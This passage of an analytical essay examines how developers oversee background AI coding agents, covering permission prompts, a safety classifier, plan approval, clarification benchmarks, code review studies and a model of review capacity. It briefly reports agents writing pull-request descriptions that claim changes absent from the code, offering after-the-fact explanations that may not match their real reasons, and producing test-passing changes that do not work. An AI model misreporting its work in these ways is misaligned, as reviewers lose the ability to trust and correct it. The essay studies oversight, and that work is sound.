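That explanation is plausible, and people's reasons for interrupting partly support it. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while only 5% changed the requirements. But other explanations are possible. A turn without permission prompts can run longer, which leaves more time to interrupt it. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusual, and may have trusted the agent more from the start. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most of this watching was very different from supervising an agent for an hour.

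A second set of figures, from August, makes step approval look much worse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex. The approval rate alone shows very little, because most prompts concern harmless commands. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of steps in the invented example, where 3% are wrong.

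The better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) decides instead of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

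Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human approval looking weak. The testers also worked in a practice environment where they had nothing to lose, and people may take more care with their employer's database. Even so, 13.6% is far below 80%, and the fall over a session is what one would expect if repetition reduces attention. If the 13.6% rate applied to the invented task, step approval would leave an undetected error in 41% of cases, which is hardly better than no check.

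Many users had already stopped answering permission prompts. In the same data, 62% had at some point switched permission checks off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. For many developers, the alternative to final review is therefore a form of step approval they have largely disabled.

The experiment tested whether people notice dangerous actions, not whether they notice that an agent has misunderstood the task. Permission prompts seem a poor place to catch misunderstandings, since each one shows a single action with little of the reasoning behind it. A request to run the test suite, for example, looks the same whether the code uses the customer's clock or the warehouse's. Auto mode can also let through an edit that is safe but wrong, because its classifier targets actions that are destructive, irreversible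 or aimed outside the user's environment. Developers who turn it on leave much of the safety checking to a model and most of the checking for correctness until the end.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Kai, an engineer in Anthropic's customer account *Running auto mode in production*, instead decides by whether the work affects other teams. He uses auto mode for all of his coding, usually with three or four sessions open at once, and checks in when he needs to. He goes back to approving each action when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf.

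### More effort goes into the task description

A developer who won't be there to correct the agent has to anticipate what it might get wrong. Some of the attention she would have given to approving steps goes into writing the task instead. This isn't worthwhile when writing the task takes longer than doing the work.

In Sentry's *Shipping Features Without Writing Code*, an engineer at the company, which makes error-tracking software, says that for a long time they found little use for background agents. Writing a good enough prompt usually took more energy than finishing the job with autocomplete or by hand. Once, the engineer let AI write the code and got so many bugs that they threw everything away and started again.

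This changed with a feature that reads a proposed code change, works out which functions it touches and warns the developer about known bugs in them. The feature needed a separate parser for each programming language. The engineer had added Ruby and PHP by hand without knowing either language, which took a lot of searching and trial and error. Users were asking for C#, another unfamiliar language, but the team kept putting it off because of the research involved.

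This time the engineer gave Cursor's background agent two sentences and a link to the earlier pull request. The agent wrote a C# parser modelled on the Ruby version and added tests. After a second short request, it added a switch for releasing the feature gradually. The engineer then wrote extra tests, reviewed the code thoroughly and found that the parser recognised most C# method signatures.

The account gives four reasons for the success: the task was well defined, an existing parser served as an example, the change did not touch the core business logic, and the project already had tests to imitate. These conditions also explain why a two-sentence prompt was enough. The engineer had already written most of the specification, as code, more than a year before, and had since reorganised that code to make adding a language easy. A team without such an example would have had to put much more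 into the prompt.

This is one favourable anecdote on a company blog, and it leaves doubt about how well the engineer could review the finished parser. Judging whether a parser handles C# properly takes some knowledge of C#, and the engineer was pleased not to have needed it. Extra tests help, but the person writing them has to know which cases to try. For Ruby and PHP, the engineer had worked through the documentation, which was tedious but presumably made it easier to judge the result.

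### Approving a plan before the work starts

Jules and Copilot both offer plan approval, which lets a person check the agent's plan after the task is written and before the agent carries it out. In the shop example, the agent might write in its plan that the date will follow the warehouse's clock, and the developer could correct that one sentence before any code depended on it.

People seem to take plan review more seriously than permission prompts. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of permission requests. The gap doesn't measure how much better plan review is at finding errors, because developers probably ask for plans when a task is difficult or when they expect to discuss it, and some rejections are just requests for a different approach. But a plan is easier to read carefully than one of many requests to run a command, because it arrives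 once, in ordinary language, and covers a decision the developer is likely to have an opinion about.

In the same invented example, suppose correcting the plan lowers the chance of a serious error at each step from 3% to 2%. Then 33% of tasks contain a serious error, and a final review that catches 60% of faulty tasks misses errors in 13% of all tasks. This is close to the 11% for attentive step approval, and the developer reads only the plan and the finished change instead of twenty steps.

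A plan only helps with assumptions the agent has written down. The agent may not mention the time zone because nothing has yet suggested there is a choice to make, and it may depart from the plan later. For gaps like these, the agent would have to notice that something is missing and ask.

### Whether agents ask when they should

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ambig-SWE* (originally titled *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*), using 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. A language model rewrote each one as a vague summary. Agents then received the full issue, only the summary, or the summary and access to a simulated user who had the full issue and would answer questions. Agents with access to the simulated user were told they had to ask questions.

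Every model solved significantly more issues when it could ask questions than when it had only the summary, but significantly fewer than when it had the full text. Claude Sonnet 4 used the answers best and reached 89% of its full-text performance, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. The largest relative gain over the summary alone was 74%.

The agents did much worse when they had to decide whether to ask. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave them either a full issue or a summary and made questions optional. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, it asked no questions on 44% of the summaries. When told that questions were critical to success, it missed 18% and asked unnecessary questions on 3% of the full issues, which was by far the best result. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the prompt encouraged it. Llama,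 when encouraged, asked about nearly every issue, including more than 90% of those that needed no clarification.

The summaries left out more detail than most real vague requests, which more often include an error message or a piece of code. This makes the models' failure to ask questions more worrying, since the gaps should have been easier to notice. The simulated user was probably more cooperative than a busy colleague, so asking may help less in practice. The models tested are also old by now.

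*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) made the problem harder by using gaps that mostly become apparent during the work. Each task hid three to five of them, such as a missing fallback value for a parser that fails, or two requirements that conflict. The agent could question a simulated human, who answered only questions about the gaps. On the 150 software engineering tasks, four leading models of early 2026 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 67% to 85% of tasks when they had all the information. When they had to judge what to ask, they succeeded on only 1% to 9%. They identified only 24% to 36% of the gaps, and many of their questions were irrelevant.

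Much of that collapse comes from the study's design. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never passed without asking, and missing a single gap was enough to fail. Ordinary requests have fewer gaps like these, and a sensible guess is often right. The low share of gaps that agents found is more informative because it directly measures how well they ask. Developers can also train models to ask better. When the same researchers rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions, it improved at both asking and completing tasks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) similarly measures which kinds of missing information affect success and uses the results to train a model to ask questions.

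The newest experiment is more encouraging. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks based on software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client and then wrote the software without further help. A task counted as a success only if the software passed every acceptance test. The experiment tested two of the cheaper models. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 6% of tasks without questions, 49% with questions and 75% when given the complete requirements. The figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5%, 39% and 71%.

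Asking questions therefore recovered more than half of what was missing for both models, though only slightly more than half for GLM. But the instructions told the agents to clarify the critical details, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have asked unprompted. The agents also stopped asking too early. Across all nine models, the typical agent ended the conversation when the client had fully explained only a third to a half of the hidden requirements. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best score, still failed 33 of the 100 tasks.

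Anthropic found that, in everyday use, Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. Anthropic warns that some of these questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. The data come from interactive sessions, in which someone is probably nearby to reply. A background agent that asks a good question at six in the evening may wait until morning for the answer, so its developer has some reason to prefer an agent that guesses.

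### Answers and corrections that arrive late

A message during the run can correct a wrong assumption that neither the task description nor the plan caught. How much it helps depends on when it arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of timing by removing one piece of information from a task and supplying it partway through, at points based on how long a fully informed run usually took. The table gives the share of cases in which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

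| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, coding tasks | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input data, coding tasks | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Constraint, coding tasks | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |

In the tool-use tasks, where an agent makes a few calls to outside services, learning the goal halfway through was almost useless. Gulati and colleagues conclude from results like this that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their coding results don't support so strong a claim. In the coding tasks, a late answer was less useful than an early one but clearly better than none. This makes sense because an agent can usually rewrite code it has already written. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and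 model, so the differences between neighbouring columns mean little.

Late correction also wastes work. On the coding tasks, the number of early actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from about 1 to about 10 as the message moved from the start of the run to near the end. Some of those actions may have taught the agent something, so these counts are upper limits on the wasted work.

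On their own, the models in this study did not ask early. Each model ran 100 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Li and colleagues found that agents did worse when they could alternate between asking questions and coding than when they had to finish their questions first. Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers, though they did not test this directly. A stronger model might handle the alternation better.

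This result is mostly compatible with the finding that many gaps are discovered only during the work, because an agent can explore the code or data before it starts building. On a set of database tasks, Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data, but only 11% from the written task alone. The agents in the Upwork experiment could inspect the project's files before and between their questions, and only had to wait to build. In the earlier study of vague issues, the Claude Sonnet models also explored the code first, and got about as much information from four questions as Qwen did from six. This evidence suggests that the best time to leave an agent alone is after it has read the code and asked its questions, when it starts to write.

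### Giving the agent smaller tasks

A developer can also check the agent's work more often by splitting the task into parts. The Sentry engineer did this by asking for the parser first and the release switch afterwards. If the agent had misunderstood the parser, the engineer could have corrected the mistake before anything else depended on it.

Splitting a task into smaller changes clearly reduces rework, but it doesn't necessarily reduce missed errors. Suppose the hypothetical 20-step task becomes four tasks of five steps, each with its own final review. About 14% of the small tasks contain an error. If the reviewer still catches 60% of the faulty ones, the chance that at least one faulty task gets through is 21%, slightly worse than the 18% for a single review of the whole. This is because a reviewer who rejects a large change for one error also holds back any others in it.

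Splitting starts to help once the reviewer catches about 65% of faulty small tasks. At 75%, the chance of a missed error falls to 13%. This seems achievable for one developer with one agent, since five steps' worth of code should be easier to read carefully than twenty. It becomes harder if she starts more runs because each is shorter. Each small task brings an interruption, and a reviewer facing a long series of small, mostly correct changes is in a similar position to the testers after their fiftieth prompt.

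## What a reviewer can and cannot learn from a finished pull request

The comparison of step approval and final review assumed that a final reviewer catches 60% of faulty changes, and the result depends heavily on that number. In the same 20-step task, a reviewer who catches 80% lets an error through 9% of the time, while one who catches 30% does so 32% of the time. The actual catch rate depends on what a person can work out from a diff, a description and some test results, often without having requested the change or seen any of the work being done.

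### What a reviewer does with a diff

A reviewer who opens the pull request for the online shop's delivery date has to work out what the change is for before she can judge anything else. She can tell from the diff that a function now uses the warehouse's time zone, but not whether the owner wanted that. She may find the answer in the issue, if whoever wrote the issue included it.

The reviewer then judges the approach. The agent may have corrected the date on the product page while the confirmation email still calculates it separately, and she'll notice only if she knows the rest of the codebase. She may also wonder why the change doesn't use a date function the project already has. A colleague who wrote the change by hand could explain that the function fails for orders placed before 2019. An agent can answer too, but the explanation it generates when asked may not be the reason it acted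 on. The person who requested the change may not know there was an alternative.

Finding defects depends less on knowing the author's reasons. A missing check for an empty address is wrong whatever the author had in mind. But some code is wrong only because it breaks a convention that the code doesn't show. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on a few planted bugs of this kind, such as an insurance calculation that always divides by 365 days instead of following the actual calendar. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was. One function interpolated interest rates by the wrong method. In all five runs, the AI reviewer flagged an assumption about sorting instead and declared the function correct. The test was small. A person who works in insurance or finance would know things the models missed, but a human reviewer from outside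 the field would have much the same difficulty as the models.

Last, she decides whether she has enough evidence to approve. The author's reasons help here too, because they show which cases were risky and therefore which tests to look for.

The reviewer may know more about the request behind an agent's change than about the one behind a colleague's, because someone had to write the agent's task down, while people often agree on a change in conversation. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed code with a label that attributed parts of it to an AI tool and included the supposed prompt. Fourteen of them used the prompt, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. But a prompt records only what the requester asked for, and the agent may have chosen the warehouse's clock itself.

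### What people find when they review human code

Research on human-written code gives an incomplete baseline. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) studied reviewing at Microsoft through interviews and surveys of developers and managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Developers most often said they reviewed code to find defects, but only 14% of the comments were about defects, mostly small logic errors. Another 29% suggested improvements to code that already worked. Reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change and the reasons for it.

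*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, another Microsoft study, published two years later by Jacek Czerwonka, Michaela Greiler and Jack Tilford, reported that about 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect and at least half were about how easy the code would be to maintain. The title overstates these findings. A reviewer who writes nine comments about naming and one about a fault that would have deleted customer records has found a very important bug. The share of comments that mention defects also can't show what share of the defects reviewers caught, because nobody knows how many there were.

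The usual advice about the size of a change and the speed of review comes largely from a ten-month study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, covering 3.2 million lines of code. SmartBear, which sold the review tool the Cisco teams used, published the study in 2006. Reviewers logged fewer defects per line when a change was longer than roughly 200 to 400 lines, or when they read faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour. The study counted only the defects reviewers found, so the larger changes may simply have contained fewer defects per line. Still, the result fits the ordinary experience of losing concentration in a long diff.

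Google keeps its changes well under that size. *Modern Code Review: A Case Study at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) reports a median of 24 lines altered per change, based on about nine million reviewed changes, most of which had a single reviewer. The study describes how Google reviews code and how satisfied its developers are, but it doesn't test whether small changes let fewer bugs through.

This baseline supports modest expectations of final review. People use it to improve code and to learn what their colleagues are doing. They catch some defects, probably more when the change is short, but none of the four studies gives a detection rate. Much of the benefit also came from having an author who could answer questions and might write the next change differently because of the review.

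### Tests, descriptions and passing checks

An agent can make up for some of what the reviewer didn't see by supplying evidence about its own work. Tests are the most useful kind, because she can run them. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, examined about 33,600 agent pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub, keeping to projects with more than 100 stars. The share that added or changed a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. The agents differed a lot:

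| Agent | Pull requests that touched a test file, July 2025 | Median lines changed, no test files | Median lines changed, with test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 55% | 183 | 1,736 |
| Codex | 58% | 39 | 133 |
| Copilot | 44% | 49 | 323 |
| Cursor | 23% | 139 | 852 |
| Devin | 34% | 78 | 335 |

Some of the differences in the first column come from the kind of work people gave each agent. Documentation fixes don't need tests, and agents that did more documentation work touched fewer test files.

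The other two columns show that agent pull requests with tests were much larger than those without, so the reviewer gets more evidence but also has more to read. The tests account for only part of the difference, because people and agents tend to include tests with bigger changes. For Claude Code and Cursor, the median pull request with tests was well above the size at which Cisco's reviewers began to find less. The figures add up the lines changed in every commit, so a line the agent rewrote counts more than once, and the final diff may be considerably shorter.

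Haque and colleagues counted test files without judging the tests, and a change to a test can weaken it. They found that many of the agents' tests needed more work. Among pull requests whose test files all came with the first submission, 59% of Devin's and 4% of Codex's had at least one of those files changed later. Codex's tests may have been better, or people may have looked at them less. The data can't separate these explanations or show whether a person or the agent made the later changes.

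When the same agent wrote the code and the tests, even good tests can share its assumptions, as with the shop's tests that expect the warehouse's date. Such tests confirm that the code does what the agent intended, which the reviewer had little reason to doubt. Tests that existed before the run are better evidence because they don't share the agent's assumptions, as long as the agent hasn't changed them. A reviewer short of time could reasonably start with any old tests that the diff changes.

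A pull request's description is easier to read than its tests but less reliable. Gong and colleagues studied 23,247 agent pull requests in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) and found a serious mismatch between description and code in 406 of them, or 1.7%. The most common problem was a description that claimed changes the code didn't contain. People merged 28% of the mismatched pull requests, compared with 80% of the others. Reviewers may have noticed the false claims, or agents that leave out part of the work may also tend to do the rest badly.

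A rate of 1.7% is reassuringly low, and a careful reader can find this kind of fault by comparing the description with the diff. But a description can match the code and still mislead. "Delivery dates now follow the warehouse's time zone" would accurately describe the wrong fix, but it at least states the assumption, so the reviewer might notice it. "Fixes delivery dates for Australian customers" would leave the assumption out.

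Explanations can also influence people whether or not the explanations are correct. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-written solutions to a coding problem, some with AI-written comments and some without. The comments significantly affected how closely the programmers' own submissions followed the AI's code, for experienced programmers as well as beginners. The participants were writing code, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about review, but it gives reviewers some reason to look at the code before reading the agent's account of it.

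Passing automatic checks is, on its own, the weakest of the common signals, and many reviewers seem to treat it that way. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers about changes that had passed these checks. For all eight types of change, respondents were less willing to accept a change without further explanation if it came from an AI rather than a person. For added tests, 81 rated the AI's change lower and 39 rated it higher. For refactoring, 146 rated it lower and 21 higher. The effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these gaps suggest, because the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently.

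The strong reaction to refactoring makes sense because a successful refactoring, unlike most new features, gives a reviewer no new visible behaviour to try out. She has to trust that the existing tests cover everything the code did before.

### Agent changes that passed the tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared experienced reviewers' judgments with test results. METR paid four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 agent-written changes, covering 95 issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers reviewed them in GitHub, and METR did not tell them which changes came from agents.

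METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually merged. Maintainers from those projects accepted only 68% of them, although they rated the average one as 90% of the way to being acceptable. This suggests that approval depends a good deal on who is reviewing. METR allowed for that variation by treating a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score.

After that adjustment, the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the agent changes that passed the tests. Without it, they accepted only a third to a half. The gap appeared in all three projects. The maintainers objected mainly to poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to fix the original problem. Objections about quality could partly reflect taste or house style, but the other two kinds mean that a maintainer thought code that passed the tests didn't work.

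The study is less favourable to agents than ordinary use would be, since each agent had one attempt and could not respond to comments. Other conditions favoured the agents. METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, and the issues were small, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average. The maintainers could not see the usual automatic checks and had only METR's word that the changes had passed. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so today's agents may do considerably better.

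Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now marks the benchmark as "Flawed". That is a good reason to distrust scores on it, but it matters less for METR's comparison, which relies on maintainers' opinions of changes that had already passed the tests. METR also checked whether the tests rejected valid fixes, and found that this had happened for only one of 27 issues.

The result is encouraging about human review in one way, because maintainers who knew their projects well found problems in small diffs that the tests had missed, without having watched the agent work. But METR had no independent list of the faults in each change, so it could count the changes that maintainers rejected and couldn't tell how many of the accepted ones were also wrong.

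### What reviewers say they need before approving

For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they judge human-written and mainly AI-written pull requests. More than three-quarters had reviewed at least ten mainly AI-written ones. The survey didn't separate background agents from interactive ones, so its results apply to AI-written pull requests in general.

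| Stated judgment | Human pull request | AI pull request |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 53% | 16% |
| Would approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41% | 24% |
| Would approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 29% | 55% |
| Would block a change while part of it stays uncertain | 19% | 44% |
| Ask for clarification about complicated logic | 71% | 50% |
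| Would stop reviewing because ownership is unclear | 15% | 29% |

More respondents said they would run or inspect the tests on an AI pull request (65%) than on a human one (52%), but they were less willing to treat the tests as sufficient evidence. That is reasonable if the same system wrote both the tests and the code. One in five said they might check AI code by rewriting part of the logic themselves, about twice the share for human code, though this would mean doing some of the work the agent was supposed to save.

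The drop in requests for clarification is probably the most revealing result in the table. Reviewers put questions about a human pull request to its author, but for an AI pull request the survey described asking the person who wrote the prompt, and respondents seemed to expect less from that conversation. Of the 158 who explained why AI pull requests were harder to approve, 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project or its business rules, and 30% mentioned unclear intent. They also said they spend relatively less of their review time working out the intent from the description, perhaps because they don't expect to find it there.

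About 35% of respondents started with at least as much trust in AI pull requests as in human ones, and half used the same standard for approving both. Respondents reported using about the same number of checking methods for each, so the reviews they described differed more in kind than in length.

All of these figures are self-reported, and no one checked them against the respondents' reviews. The survey always asked about human code first, with the question about AI code beside it, which encourages people to contrast the two. Some respondents may also have described how they would like to review. Answers about blocking uncertain changes mean little for pull requests that nobody reads, and Rahman and colleagues cite research on public repositories in which many agent pull requests received no human review.

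### How many defects people catch

A search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that gave people agent-written pull requests with known defects and reported what share of the defects they detected. One may exist, perhaps inside a company. Without such data, nobody can replace the 60% in the worked example with a well-supported figure, and the case for moving the human check to the end of the task depends on an unknown detection rate.

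An eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues asked 32 practitioners to review four short Python files with planted faults. Humans had written all of the code before October 2021, but some sections were labelled as AI-generated. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled sections, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. Their eyes moved across the code in much the same way with or without the label, which the researchers take as a sign that the label did not make them more thorough. The researchers had told participants that their performance would not be assessed and, frustratingly, did not measure how many of the faults they found.

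The extra looking might have helped, since Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at faulty code also found more bugs. They also cite an experiment in which reviewers who believed a machine had written a patch turned their attention from the code to the tests. With a background agent, reviewers could similarly turn from the agent's code to the agent's own evidence about it.

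*The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) recorded whether people made the right decision. In the study, 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected one suggested edit to it, which was sometimes correct and sometimes wrong. Participants accepted wrong edits significantly more often when the surrounding code was complex. Labeling the edit as a person's or an AI's made no statistically supported difference.

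That second result seems to conflict with the surveys, where most people said they trust AI code less, but both can be true. A reviewer may feel more suspicious, look for longer and still reach the same decision, especially if the label is all she has to go on. The surveys also asked about whole pull requests with missing authors and doubtful tests, while the experiment changed a single word on the screen. Still, the experiment's result is a reason not to assume that people who say they are stricter with AI code catch more of its errors.

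The finding about complexity probably carries over to agent pull requests, in which case reviewers detect the smallest share of errors where they most need to catch them. But accepting or rejecting one suggested edit is easier than reviewing a finished change, because the participant already knows where to look. The reviewer of the delivery-date repair has to notice the time zone before she can decide whether it is right.

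Researchers have measured detection much more directly for AI reviewers than for human reviewers. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found that the best systems caught about a third of known defects. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reported that its best agent caught 80% of the bugs that people had found before a merge and 64% of those they found afterwards. The later bugs had got past whatever review the projects did, which shows that human reviewers miss some bugs. The benchmark can't be used to calculate how often they do, because it contains only bugs that somebody eventually found.

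Measuring the human rate looks feasible. Researchers could adapt the permission-prompt experiment by hiding one faulty agent-written pull request, with its own passing tests, in a normal day's queue of thirty. Reviewers would need to be unaware of which behaviour the researchers were measuring, and the queue would need to be long enough to tire them.

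## How review capacity limits the gain from faster code production

Reviewers get through fewer changes in a day when they check each one carefully enough to catch most faults. If a team's agents open more pull requests than its reviewers can read at that pace, the rest wait, or someone merges them with less scrutiny. Demirer and colleagues built this limit into a formal model of software production and compared the model with the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers. They found a gap between coding activity and released software, as one would expect if human review were limiting the gains. But their data don't cover review itself, and other causes could produce the same gap.

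### Thirty pull requests and four hours

The model divides software production into six stages: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases, which are the numbered versions a project publishes. At each stage, someone has to put effort into turning the previous stage's output into something larger, such as arranging commits into a coherent pull request. AI can make a person faster at this work, as autocomplete does for writing code. Where it instead produces output that a person has to review, the useful amount is

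min(a, φh)

where a is the amount the agent produces, h is the time people spend reviewing, and φ (phi) is the amount they can review per unit of time. "Min" means the smaller of the two quantities.

Suppose a team's agents open 30 pull requests a day (a = 30), and its reviewers can review three an hour (φ = 3) for a combined four hours a day (h = 4). The team then reviews 12 pull requests a day (φh = 12) and leaves 18 waiting, so 90 are waiting after five days. Doubling the number of agent runs would not increase the number reviewed, while one more hour of review a day would add three. Reviewing all 30 would take ten hours a day.

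The formula counts only the output that is useful now and does not include a queue. In the model, the person who prompts the agent also bears the cost of running it and reviews its work herself, so she has no reason to request 30 pull requests when she can read only 12. In a team, the requester and the reviewer are often different people. A product manager can ask an agent for a change without spending the 20 minutes an engineer needs to review it, so the requests may not stop at 12.

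The team could also clear the 30 pull requests by raising φ from 3 to 7.5 an hour, which means spending eight minutes on each one instead of 20. This might be a real improvement if the agent submits smaller changes, includes tests the reviewers trust, and specifies in the description which clock the delivery date follows. But φ also rises if reviewers read less, and the formula gives 30 useful pull requests either way.

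The difference would appear in the number of errors, which the formula leaves out. In the earlier invented example, where 46% of tasks contain a serious error, suppose reviewers catch 60% of the faulty changes when they take 20 minutes per review and 30% when they take eight. Switching to the shorter reviews would then raise the number of faulty changes the team approves from about two a day to about 10. Demirer and colleagues treat φ as a measure of AI quality that becomes infinite under full automation. But φ would also be infinite for a team that merged everything unread, even if its agent were no better.

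### How much of a gain reaches the next stage

In the queue example, extra code cannot make up for missing review at all. The full model allows some substitution between the two. To see how far a gain travels, Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at a stage fixed and multiply the output arriving from the stage below by a factor A. Output at the stage then rises by the factor

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

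The symbol θ (theta) is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the work arriving from the stage below increases by 1%, for small changes. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily incoming work can replace human effort. When σ is close to zero, the stage needs the two in fixed proportions, as in the queue. When σ is above 1, plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. The symbol ρ (rho) is σ rewritten to keep the formula short.

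Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, an illustrative value, and upstream output doubles, A^ρ is 2^−3, or 0.125, and the bracket comes to 0.5625. Raising that to the power of −1/3 gives 1.21, so the next stage produces 21% more, which is most of the possible gain. A tenfold rise in upstream output gives 26%, which is effectively the ceiling, because A^ρ shrinks towards zero as A grows and the bracket cannot fall below 0.5.

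The ceiling depends heavily on σ. With θ still at 0.5, the ceiling is 100% if σ is 0.5 and 700% if σ is 0.75, and there is no ceiling once σ reaches 1. A modest error in estimating σ could therefore make a severe bottleneck look mild.

The losses also accumulate from stage to stage, so a tool that enters late in the process has an advantage. With Demirer and colleagues' own fitted value of 0.75 for θ, the formula implies that an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, because the gain has to pass through five further stages. An unlimited supply of pull requests, which are two stages away from a release, would raise releases by about 32%. This is a reason to expect more from background agents than from autocomplete, even if no one reviews faster.

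All of these calculations assume that engineers divide their time as they did before. Real teams can move people to review, and agents free up some of the time engineers used to spend writing code. If the engineers in the queue example review for six hours a day instead of four, they get through 18 pull requests. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that developers would adjust in this way, but found no simple formula for the outcome. The ceilings are therefore better read as limits for a team that doesn't change how it divides its work.

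### What the study measured

In a matched event study, Demirer and colleagues paired each developer who adopted a tool with one who never adopted any of the tools in the study and who had been active at the same time of year, one year earlier. They used the earlier year because a comparison group from the same year might have included people using AI without leaving a public trace. They then compared each developer's weekly output with her average over the 11 weeks before adoption. The table gives the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when most of the initial burst of experimenting had passed. Its last column shows the same comparison for Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software with everything it needs to run.

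| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Background agents | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 183% |
| Files touched | 51% | 187% | 52% | 68% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 23% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 22% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 4% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated | 12% |

The study's headline figures add together its estimates for three generations of AI tools. Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when interactive agents are added, and 180% when background agents are added too. Releases rise by 30%, but that figure includes only autocomplete (10%) and interactive agents (20%), so comparing it with 180% sets releases from two kinds of tool against commits from three. Without background agents, the increases are about 145% for commits and 30% for releases, still a very large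 gap.

Demirer and colleagues give two reasons for the empty cell. Background agents cannot publish a release on their own, and it is hard to tell how much they contributed to the releases of the projects they worked on. Only the second is a good reason, since a person can publish a release full of agent-written code. Releases rose by 38% among developers who adopted Copilot's background agent and did not change among those who adopted Codex. Demirer and colleagues count these results under interactive agents. Most of these developers probably used both kinds, so neither figure isolates the effect of unattended work. Applying the fitted formula to the 72% rise in pull requests gives about 22% more releases, but nobody has measured this increase.

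The rest of the background column is less reliable than the other columns because it has no comparison group. Agent pull requests are zero before adoption by definition, so Demirer and colleagues counted what the agents produced and divided it by the developer's earlier output. They attributed any rise in the developer's own commits to interactive agents. If handing tasks to a background agent gave the developer more time to write code, that gain was wrongly counted under interactive agents.

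The 72% rise in pull requests is also less impressive than it looks, because it starts from a low base. Before adoption, these developers averaged about 5.5 commits and 0.6 pull requests a week on public projects. One agent pull request with two commits adds far more to the percentage rise in pull requests than to the percentage rise in commits. The study counted every pull request opened, whether or not it was later merged.

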